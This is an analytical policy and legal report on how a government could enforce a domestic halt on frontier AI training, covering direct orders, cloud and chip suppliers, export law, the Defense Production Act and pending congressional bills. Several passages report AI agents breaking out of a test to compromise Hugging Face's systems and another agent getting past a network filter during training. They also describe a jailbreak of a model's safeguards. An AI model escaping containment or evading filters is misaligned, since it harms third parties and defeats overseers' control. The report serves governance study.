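# Enforcing a domestic AI halt through cloud providers, chip suppliers and power utilities

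## What a halt has to stop, and who supplies the labs

In a domestic halt, a government stops frontier AI training on its own territory. It can also order that certain finished models stop running. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day, and frontier labs are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The government can order the labs to stop, and it can also order the firms that supply them with computing, chips and electricity to cut them off.

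The government measures of 2025 and 2026 that came closest to a halt had other purposes, and none was an order to stop training. A US order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, export rules governed where chips may go, and emergency electricity orders protected the grid. These measures are still useful evidence of which firms obey which orders, and how quickly.

A domestic halt is also more limited than an international one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Whether a pause of that length is worthwhile is a separate question from whether a government could enforce it.

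### Three things a government might mean

The mildest version of a halt forbids new training runs above a certain size. Training creates or improves a model by using chips to process very large amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Regulators measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips perform. For example, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that argues for a halt, prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁴.

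The same draft forbids anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40 per cent of its rated peak, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on cluster size would therefore enforce the upper threshold much better than the lower one.

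Somebody has to count the computing used against a threshold, and people disagree about what to include. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that some would count only pre-training, the long first phase, while others would add the computing used for post-training (the later rounds that refine a model) and for running the model. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get the same capability out of less computing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would then fit under a 10²⁴ limit in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. For a threshold-based halt to last, the threshold must therefore fall over time or research must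 be restricted.

A government could instead forbid all further training, including post-training. This would remove the need for counting, but enforcers would still have to tell training from inference (running a finished model, for customers or inside the lab), because the same chips can do both. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, while chips in training mostly read data stored nearby. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network use. Nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. This kind of halt therefore needs either an enforcer who can observe the machines or a willingness to switch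 them all off, which Barnett regards as a last resort because the benefits of inference would also be lost.

An order worded only as "halt development" would leave a lab room to pause some work and continue the rest, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Its policy for that level refers to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued, as Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop*.

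Forbidding the use of certain models is a separate task, because their training may already be over. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate because controls on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Public use ends when the lab or its cloud provider turns off the service. Use inside the lab is harder to see and may matter more, since a model able to do AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone.

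### Thousands of chips to train, a few to run

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips), while the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. During training, the chips work on one shared set of weights and must keep exchanging results, so it helps to place them close together with very fast connections. Copies of the finished model don't need this during inference, because each answers requests by itself. A lab that serves millions of people runs many copies in parallel.

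Mainly because of this difference in scale, a government could enforce a ban on big training runs more easily than a ban on use. The vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers, so inspectors would have few sites to check for big training runs. Use is harder to locate because models are easy to copy and move. The weights of the largest openly published models come to around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Cutting off the large data centers would immediately end a mass-market service, but it would not ensure that every copy of the model was gone.

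Two developments could weaken the contrast. If methods for training across many small, separate clusters improve enough, the short list of training sites will become a long one. Models that get better results by "thinking" for longer also shift some computing from training to inference, so the most demanding use of a model may again need a big site. Barnett ties the sharp distinction to current methods, but it seems a safe enough basis for a halt ordered in the next year or so.

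### From the chip to the lab

Computing is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because it is physical. A government can keep chips away from a particular company, but data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold. At several steps in chipmaking, a handful of firms, often only one, dominate the market. For a halt, it matters whether a firm delivers its product once or has to keep delivering it, because a government can cut off only continuing supply with immediate effect.

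The supply chain starts with the chip designer, most often Nvidia, and the foundry that manufactures the chips, usually TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry depends on a few makers of special memory and lithography machines. These companies supply a lab's chips once rather than continuously, since a chip that has left the factory works for years without further permission from its maker, though there are proposals to change that.

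Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into complete machines, and they too deliver each machine only once. Chip suppliers can pass an instruction on to them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told these two companies and others to stop shipping AI servers to customers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. The US government had just begun to require export licences from cloud providers there, to keep Chinese companies from renting the chips. Banks reportedly stopped extending $500 million in credit to one Singapore cloud company. This case involved export controls abroad rather than a domestic halt, and a shipping stop of this kind affects only new deliveries.

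Starting with the data-center owner, supply is continuous. The owner provides the building, cooling and network connection, and servers have to shut down without cooling. The owner may be a landlord, a cloud company or the lab itself.

Cloud providers rent out computing by the hour or under long contracts. The biggest, called hyperscalers, run very large data centers and include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. When a provider suspends a customer, that customer loses access to the chips but others can still use them, which makes suspension the most selective way to cut off a lab's supply. But a customer that one provider turns away can spread its work over several others, as Ansari notes, and some labs own their computing hardware.

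The electric utility has to deliver current at every moment, but the grid is not always a customer's only source of power. To prevent blackouts, a US emergency order in October 2026 authorised a power distributor to direct "large-load customers" to their back-up supplies if necessary, as Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. A large load is a single customer big enough for the grid operator to plan for individually, such as an AI data center. The order makes sense only if such customers can carry on without the grid, at least for a while, and a lab with its own generators could do the same during a halt. A utility also cannot single out training, because it meters the whole site and a training run looks much like a climate simulation on the meter.

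The lab comes last, and it holds what no supplier can take back: the weights, the code and the data.

An order to a chip maker therefore works differently from an order to a cloud provider. Chip makers control new deliveries but not the chips already running, so labs could keep training even if every foundry closed. Stopping production could still help sustain a long halt. Barnett and colleagues outline a moratorium on chip production that they believe could delay dangerous AI by decades, because the necessary computing power may not have been built yet. They cite forecasts that AI computing will grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Their argument weakens with every data center that opens, and it does not address how quickly a halt could begin.

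### Two routes and five questions

The obvious route is a direct order, which legally requires the lab itself to stop. The lab knows best what is running and can stop it with the least damage to anything else. But a direct order relies on the cooperation of the company that loses by it.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied, and because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez stresses that the firm itself carried out the stop. But the order concerned access, and anyone with an account could check within minutes whether the models were gone. Outsiders have no such way to check whether a training run on a lab's internal network has stopped.

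Governments learn about such runs largely from the labs' own reports, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that growing incentives to obscure the results may make those reports unreliable. Even a lab that is willing to stop may not know everything it has running. In July 2026 some 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents.

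The other route is through an intermediary, a firm that supplies the lab with something it needs and can stop supplying it. Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the idea for cloud companies, which would keep records of large customers, verify what they do and, where necessary, restrict their computing. Other industries already have such duties. Airlines must refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks must act against illicit payments. A halt may end the lab's business but takes only one customer from a supplier, so the supplier should have less reason to delay. This is only partly true of AI, because some suppliers have close ties to the labs. Microsoft has been a close partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have been close partners of Anthropic. Where a lab belongs to the company that owns the data centers, there is no independent supplier.

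Perez surveyed forty instruments written to govern AI, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding duty or power to stop something in only seven. None of the seven covers the servers that run a deployment, the chips in them or their electricity supply. The survey leaves out general law on emergencies, exports and electricity, so governments may still have authority over suppliers, but they would have to use laws that legislators wrote for other purposes.

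The levers differ enough that it helps to ask the same five questions of each.

- Who can be compelled? A law has to reach the firm in question, and that firm has to control something that the lab cannot do without.
- How fast does it work? The measure is time to effect, the time from the signing of an order to the moment the targeted computing stops. For a suspended cloud account this could be very short. For a chip embargo, which leaves the installed stock running, that moment may never come.
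- How much does it cover? Other cloud providers, computing that a lab owns and generators on the site are all ways for training to go on after the cut.
- What else does it stop? A data center may serve hospitals and banks as well as a lab. California's S.B. 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.
- How easily is it undone? Anthropic restored its two models in stages, finishing on 1 July 2026, after it had trained a filter against the weakness that the government had cited. A sudden power cut is rougher, since it can corrupt the very logs that investigators would need before anyone decides to switch back on.

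## Ordering a US lab directly

The best evidence of how a US lab responds to a direct order comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within about five hours of receiving a Commerce Department letter. The department used export law, which governs who may receive a technology but not whether an American company may build it at home. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a lab can take models offline under legal threat, but much weaker evidence about whether it would stop training.

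### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, told the government that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

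Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The government had not yet issued a written order, and the models were still online when the deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived, users had lost access to Fable.

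In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from a copy that Bloomberg saw. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but the letter did not tell the company to switch anything off.

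The shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time. A lab that had already checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept its American business. Anthropic's other models, which the letter did not cover, stayed online.

Resellers suspended Fable 5 without receiving orders themselves. GitHub (2026) suspended it across all products of its Copilot coding assistant the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Its customers could still use the older Claude models. Resellers took longer to restore the model. When Anthropic reopened its own services, it promised only to restore Fable on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, and Amazon was still working on it that week, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

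Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some press accounts round the 18 days down to two weeks, including *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

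Anthropic made concessions to get the models back. It added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Lutnick's letter ending the controls also recorded a commitment to report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Yet Anthropic maintained throughout that the jailbreak was minor. It tested its own older models and competitors' models, and all of them could reproduce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report.

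### What export law allows

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments. BIS can avoid this delay by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that a specified export now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

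BIS does not need the agreement of other departments either. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve the letter that creates the licence requirement. This helps explain how the government could issue a binding order within about a day of Amazon's call.

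This speed means that few people see the reasoning. Six days after the order, members of Congress who wrote to Commerce about it were still relying on public accounts and conversations with experts to understand what the department had done (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Is-informed letters were not new, but earlier ones had usually concerned sales to particular foreign customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it barred every foreign national in the world from using the models.

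Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the statute, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a poor fit for a restriction that also applied to Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says the firm knows of no precedent for extending that concern to every foreign person regardless of country or use.

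To reach foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Most of the legal dispute is about the word "release". Fable's users type requests and receive answers over the internet, but they never see the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch, since BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count.

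The essay also considers the government's best reply, which is that access to a model might slowly transfer the technology through distillation, where a foreign lab puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. But the regulations already exclude object code, the machine-readable version of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that there is little reason to treat access to a model more strictly merely because someone could distil it.

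BIS's own past positions also count against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, and all three were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The bill is only indirect evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote access, but it is consistent with what BIS had been telling companies for years.

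Rozenshtein is somewhat kinder to the government and finds the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But Lutnick's letter, which became public only after Rozenshtein wrote, restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best. However, the weights of a model like Fable never leave the company's servers, so a control limited to them would affect the company's foreign employees and not ordinary users.

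No court settled these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside but dropped the case once the models were back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Judges can overrule the government in such matters. In August, one struck down the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But the order's weak legal basis did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed the same evening despite disagreeing with the order. Doubtful authority is more of a problem for a halt that has to last for months, because the lab then has time to litigate and a good reason to do so.

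### Whether export law could stop training

The order covered two finished models by name and would not have applied to a new model in training, so Anthropic was free to keep training while the order was in force. It trained the new classifier during those 18 days, and on 30 June it released another model, Claude Sonnet 5. Commerce could write a broader letter covering the weights and training code of whatever a lab is currently developing, but the letter's effect would depend almost entirely on who works at the lab.

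Such a letter could be very disruptive at a lab with many foreign staff. Every employee who counts as a foreign person would need a licence to keep working with the weights or the code, and Commerce could refuse them all. Axios noted on the night of the shutdown that many foreign-born people at Anthropic need access to its models for their work. If some of them maintained the systems that keep a large run going, the run might well stop for a while.

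But the group is smaller than it sounds, because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents as well as citizens. A researcher born in India who holds a green card could keep working. The lab could reassign the others' work to colleagues the order does not cover. Training would probably become slower and clumsier, but it could continue after a reorganisation.

At a lab with no foreign staff, the letter would have almost no effect on training in the United States. An American who passes model weights to another American in San Francisco has exported nothing. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that "transfer (in-country)", a phrase in Lutnick's letter, refers in export law to a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not cover this case. The letter would affect a lab that trains in data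 centers abroad, because sending the weights there is an export. The government could force that lab to move the work to the United States, but training could continue there.

Export law would thus penalise a lab for whom it employs, although a halt is meant to restrict what the lab trains. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the June order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. If a domestic halt led them to do so, it would speed up work in the country most likely to use the time to catch up.

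Commerce could still use the same tool to put indirect pressure on a lab. It can make it very difficult for a company to sell its best model, and offer to relent in return for promises about other things. The June episode ended roughly this way, with Anthropic making commitments about future releases. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI followed a government request to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that labs were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting who gets their models.

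A government seeking a training halt could try the same bargain and refuse licences until the lab paused its runs. The threat would work best on a company that depends on selling its newest model to the public. It would be much weaker against a lab that keeps its best model for internal research or can live off investors' money for a year. A lab could also argue in court that Commerce was using a licence for a purpose the statute does not mention.

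### What labs have stopped themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training in 2026, which suggests what a cooperative lab could do under an order. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks part of the reinforcement learning (a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

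OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India, and by 25 September it had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Newspapers took this to mean that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models, but it could also mean that training continues as long as the model uses no tools. A government would have to remove this kind of ambiguity from an order before signing it.

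These episodes suggest that stopping a run is technically easy for the lab operating it. The lab can resume later from the last saved version of the model without losing much. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do seem to take longer. Under an order, the lab would not have to decide whether to stop, which should save days or weeks.

An order would do less to settle what a pause covers. In each case the lab chose which training to pause and when to resume. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for ten days after announcing the pause, then went ahead. A lab under an order would have the same detailed knowledge of its own work and a strong commercial reason to read the order narrowly. Officials who did not know the lab's individual projects would find it hard to object to that reading.

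### The bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would replace this kind of improvisation with an explicit power for the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

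The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

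Before ordering anything, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred". Four kinds of event count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
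- loss of control, which includes any case where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Events inside structured safety tests do not count. This exclusion could be disputed in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test. A company could argue that the whole episode was part of the test, and the government would presumably answer that breaking into another company's systems fell outside it.

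The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it can and confirm to Homeland Security that it has complied. The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, remote data or on-site inspection, whereas today it would largely have to rely on the lab's own account.

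A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, up to 60 days after it was issued. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches.

That fine may be too small to deter a frontier lab. At the maximum rate it comes to $7.3 billion a year, less than one per cent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in 2026. Homeland Security could impose it only after notice and a hearing, which adds delay. Another clause is probably the more serious threat, because it lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A judge could then order the company to comply, and executives who disobeyed could be jailed for contempt.

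The bill's main shortcoming for a domestic halt is that it addresses models in use, and its listed actions do not include stopping a training run. The list is open-ended, since an order "may include" any of these actions, and a determined Secretary might argue that shutting down a system includes stopping its further training. The bill also says the department should consider limits on a system's computing when it writes its rules. A lab could reasonably argue that Congress intended neither provision as a power over training.

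The bill may not cover models that a lab uses only internally. A company that has never sold anything falls outside it, however dangerous its model. A company like OpenAI qualifies through its commercial products, and the draft's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" could then include an unreleased model that took more than $100 million of computing to build. But the bill could also be read as covering only models the company offers to others. The sponsors would do well to settle this in the text, since a model's use inside the lab may matter a great deal.

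The bill would cover cloud companies only as sellers of AI. If a cloud provider earned $500 million a year from offering a lab's model to its own customers, Homeland Security could order it to stop offering the model. The bill would not cover a provider that only rents chips to a lab for training, because that provider neither operates nor sells the model.

The requirement that an incident has already happened also rules out a purely preventive halt. On the public facts, it would have ruled out even the order of June 2026. Amazon's researchers had shown that they could get around Fable's safeguards, but nobody had died, no great damage had occurred and the model had not resisted or deceived its operators. Lieu cites the June order in support of his bill, arguing that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His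 criticism of the instrument is fair, and his bill would add graduated options, but a government with the same worry as in June would still have to use export law.

Opponents can argue that the government already has enough power. Kessler argued this when House members questioned him about the June letter. He pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which sets up a voluntary scheme for labs to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An administration might well prefer the current arrangement, because a private letter leaves it free to act on whatever worries it at the time.

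This freedom troubles the other side. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all of them. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Kill Switch Act provides some of this protection through its thresholds, deadlines and route to a court. The protection is weaker for loss of control, because AI systems quite often do things that nobody intended, so a hostile Secretary could find an incident at almost any lab. Proportionality and court review would be the main safeguards against that.

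Only one of the proposals directly targets development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator is running and has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human cognitive abilities across such a range. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* quotes the proposed punishments of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

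MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but his office's announcement that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming". The bill comes much closer to a domestic halt than the Kill Switch Act, since its pause would apply directly to development and wouldn't require an incident first. The threat of prison would also put pressure on the people who run the training, who might disregard a fine that their employer pays.

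The definition would be hard to apply, however, because labs and regulators could argue at length about whether a system matches human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. An engineer facing 20 years in prison would want to know the answer before starting a training run. A limit on the computing used in training is cruder but much easier to check in advance. The pause would also last until a new cabinet-level agency had been set up and written its rules, which could take years. Meanwhile, the government would need a way to check whether the labs had stopped.

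## US emergency powers over suppliers, and their limits in court

A president unwilling to wait for Congress could try to stop the labs through their suppliers, using emergency laws that let the government direct private companies. None of these laws mentions AI training, and none clearly allows the government to order a supplier to cut off an American lab. The Defense Production Act comes closest, but Congress wrote it to secure goods and services for national defence, whereas a halt would withhold them. A supplier might well obey a legally doubtful order anyway, because the Act protects companies that comply. The lab would then have to persuade a judge to suspend the order, which has taken three to eight weeks in comparable cases.

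### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, during the Korean War, and its main section gives the president two powers. The first lets him require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, if they are capable of performing them, and to perform those contracts before all others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping and notes that the government uses it regularly, including for software and IT services. A priority order gets the government more of a product or service and may leave less for other customers, but it does not forbid sales to them.

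The other power supports allocation orders, which direct how scarce supplies are distributed. According to the text on the government's GovInfo site, it covers materials, services and facilities. The president can decide who gets them, how much and on what terms, as long as he judges that this serves national defence. Rented computing plausibly counts as a service, and a data center as a facility. Unlike export law, this power does not depend on a foreign customer.

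Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Secretary would issue an allocation order to a cloud company, but only after the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security had determined in writing that the program it supports is necessary or appropriate for national defence. *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, defines national defence broadly, including emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore present a halt as a way to protect power grids and hospitals from a model that is good at hacking.

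Under the Act, the president may not use these powers "to control the general distribution of any material" in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and critical, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018). Chips are a material, so an order about chip sales in general would need both findings. The government could argue that rented computing is a service, and that cutting off a handful of labs does not control general distribution.

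A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would tighten this limit. The president could control a civilian market only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and only for a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000. Both fines are small for a hyperscaler, but the current law also allows up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce an order.

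The Act's information powers may be its most useful part for a halt. They let the government demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when necessary to administer or enforce the Act. In a 2023 order, President Biden used them to require AI companies to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. President Trump has since rescinded that order, but a successor could issue a similar one and extend it to cloud companies. Officials could then check the labs' reports against those of the cloud companies, which would have less reason to hide what was running.

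### Protection for companies that comply

A cloud company that cut off a large customer without legal protection could face a claim for billions of dollars for breach of contract. The Defense Production Act removes most of this risk. Nobody can be held liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). The Commerce Department's regulations extend the same protection to compliance with any "official action", according to Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 700.90*.

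In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court interpreted the Defense Production Act's protection for suppliers broadly. McDonnell Douglas had delivered airliners late because officials had informally asked it to put military work first, and the court held that the Act could excuse the delays. A phone call backed by the Act might therefore be enough to protect a supplier, but a careful general counsel would still ask for a written order identifying the customer and the computing to be cut off.

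The protection makes the supplier route faster because it gives suppliers a reason to obey an order even though its legal basis is weak. They risk little beyond lost revenue by obeying, but they risk prosecution if they wait for a court to rule.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it in a stopgap funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that law, moved the end date to 11 December. Trump signed the law in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities it extended. He used the Act again in October, to expand petroleum production and refining, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production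 Act* (2026) reports.

A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Senate version had not reached the floor by 29 October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the power to issue priority and allocation orders lapses on 11 December. The section that protects companies from liability does not expire, but it would be of little use without the power to issue new orders.

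### The argument over withholding

The argument for using an allocation order in a halt is that deciding who gets a scarce service also means deciding who does not, and that the president can attach conditions. He could, for example, allow Amazon to rent out its AI chips for anything except training above a certain size. Commerce's regulations already provide for a "directive" that requires a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibits the use of selected services or facilities. A company must comply with every allocation order it can fulfill.

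Two precedents also give some support for using a power to distribute supplies to forbid an activity. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, under a wartime statute with nearly the same wording on allocation as the Defense Production Act. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to stop unapproved exports of masks and other protective equipment.

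But in both cases the government also wanted the supplies for someone else. The board closed the gold mines to free miners and machinery for copper and other metals that the war required, and the agency kept masks in the country because American hospitals were short of them. In a halt, no defence program would need the computing power. Commerce's regulations allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. An order to leave chips idle does not fit either case.

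The Act's history also counts against a shutdown power. The original version let the president requisition equipment and facilities, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Some agencies claim that the Act lets them force companies to make products they do not normally make, but Baker replies that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". A lab could make the same argument against a power to stop production.

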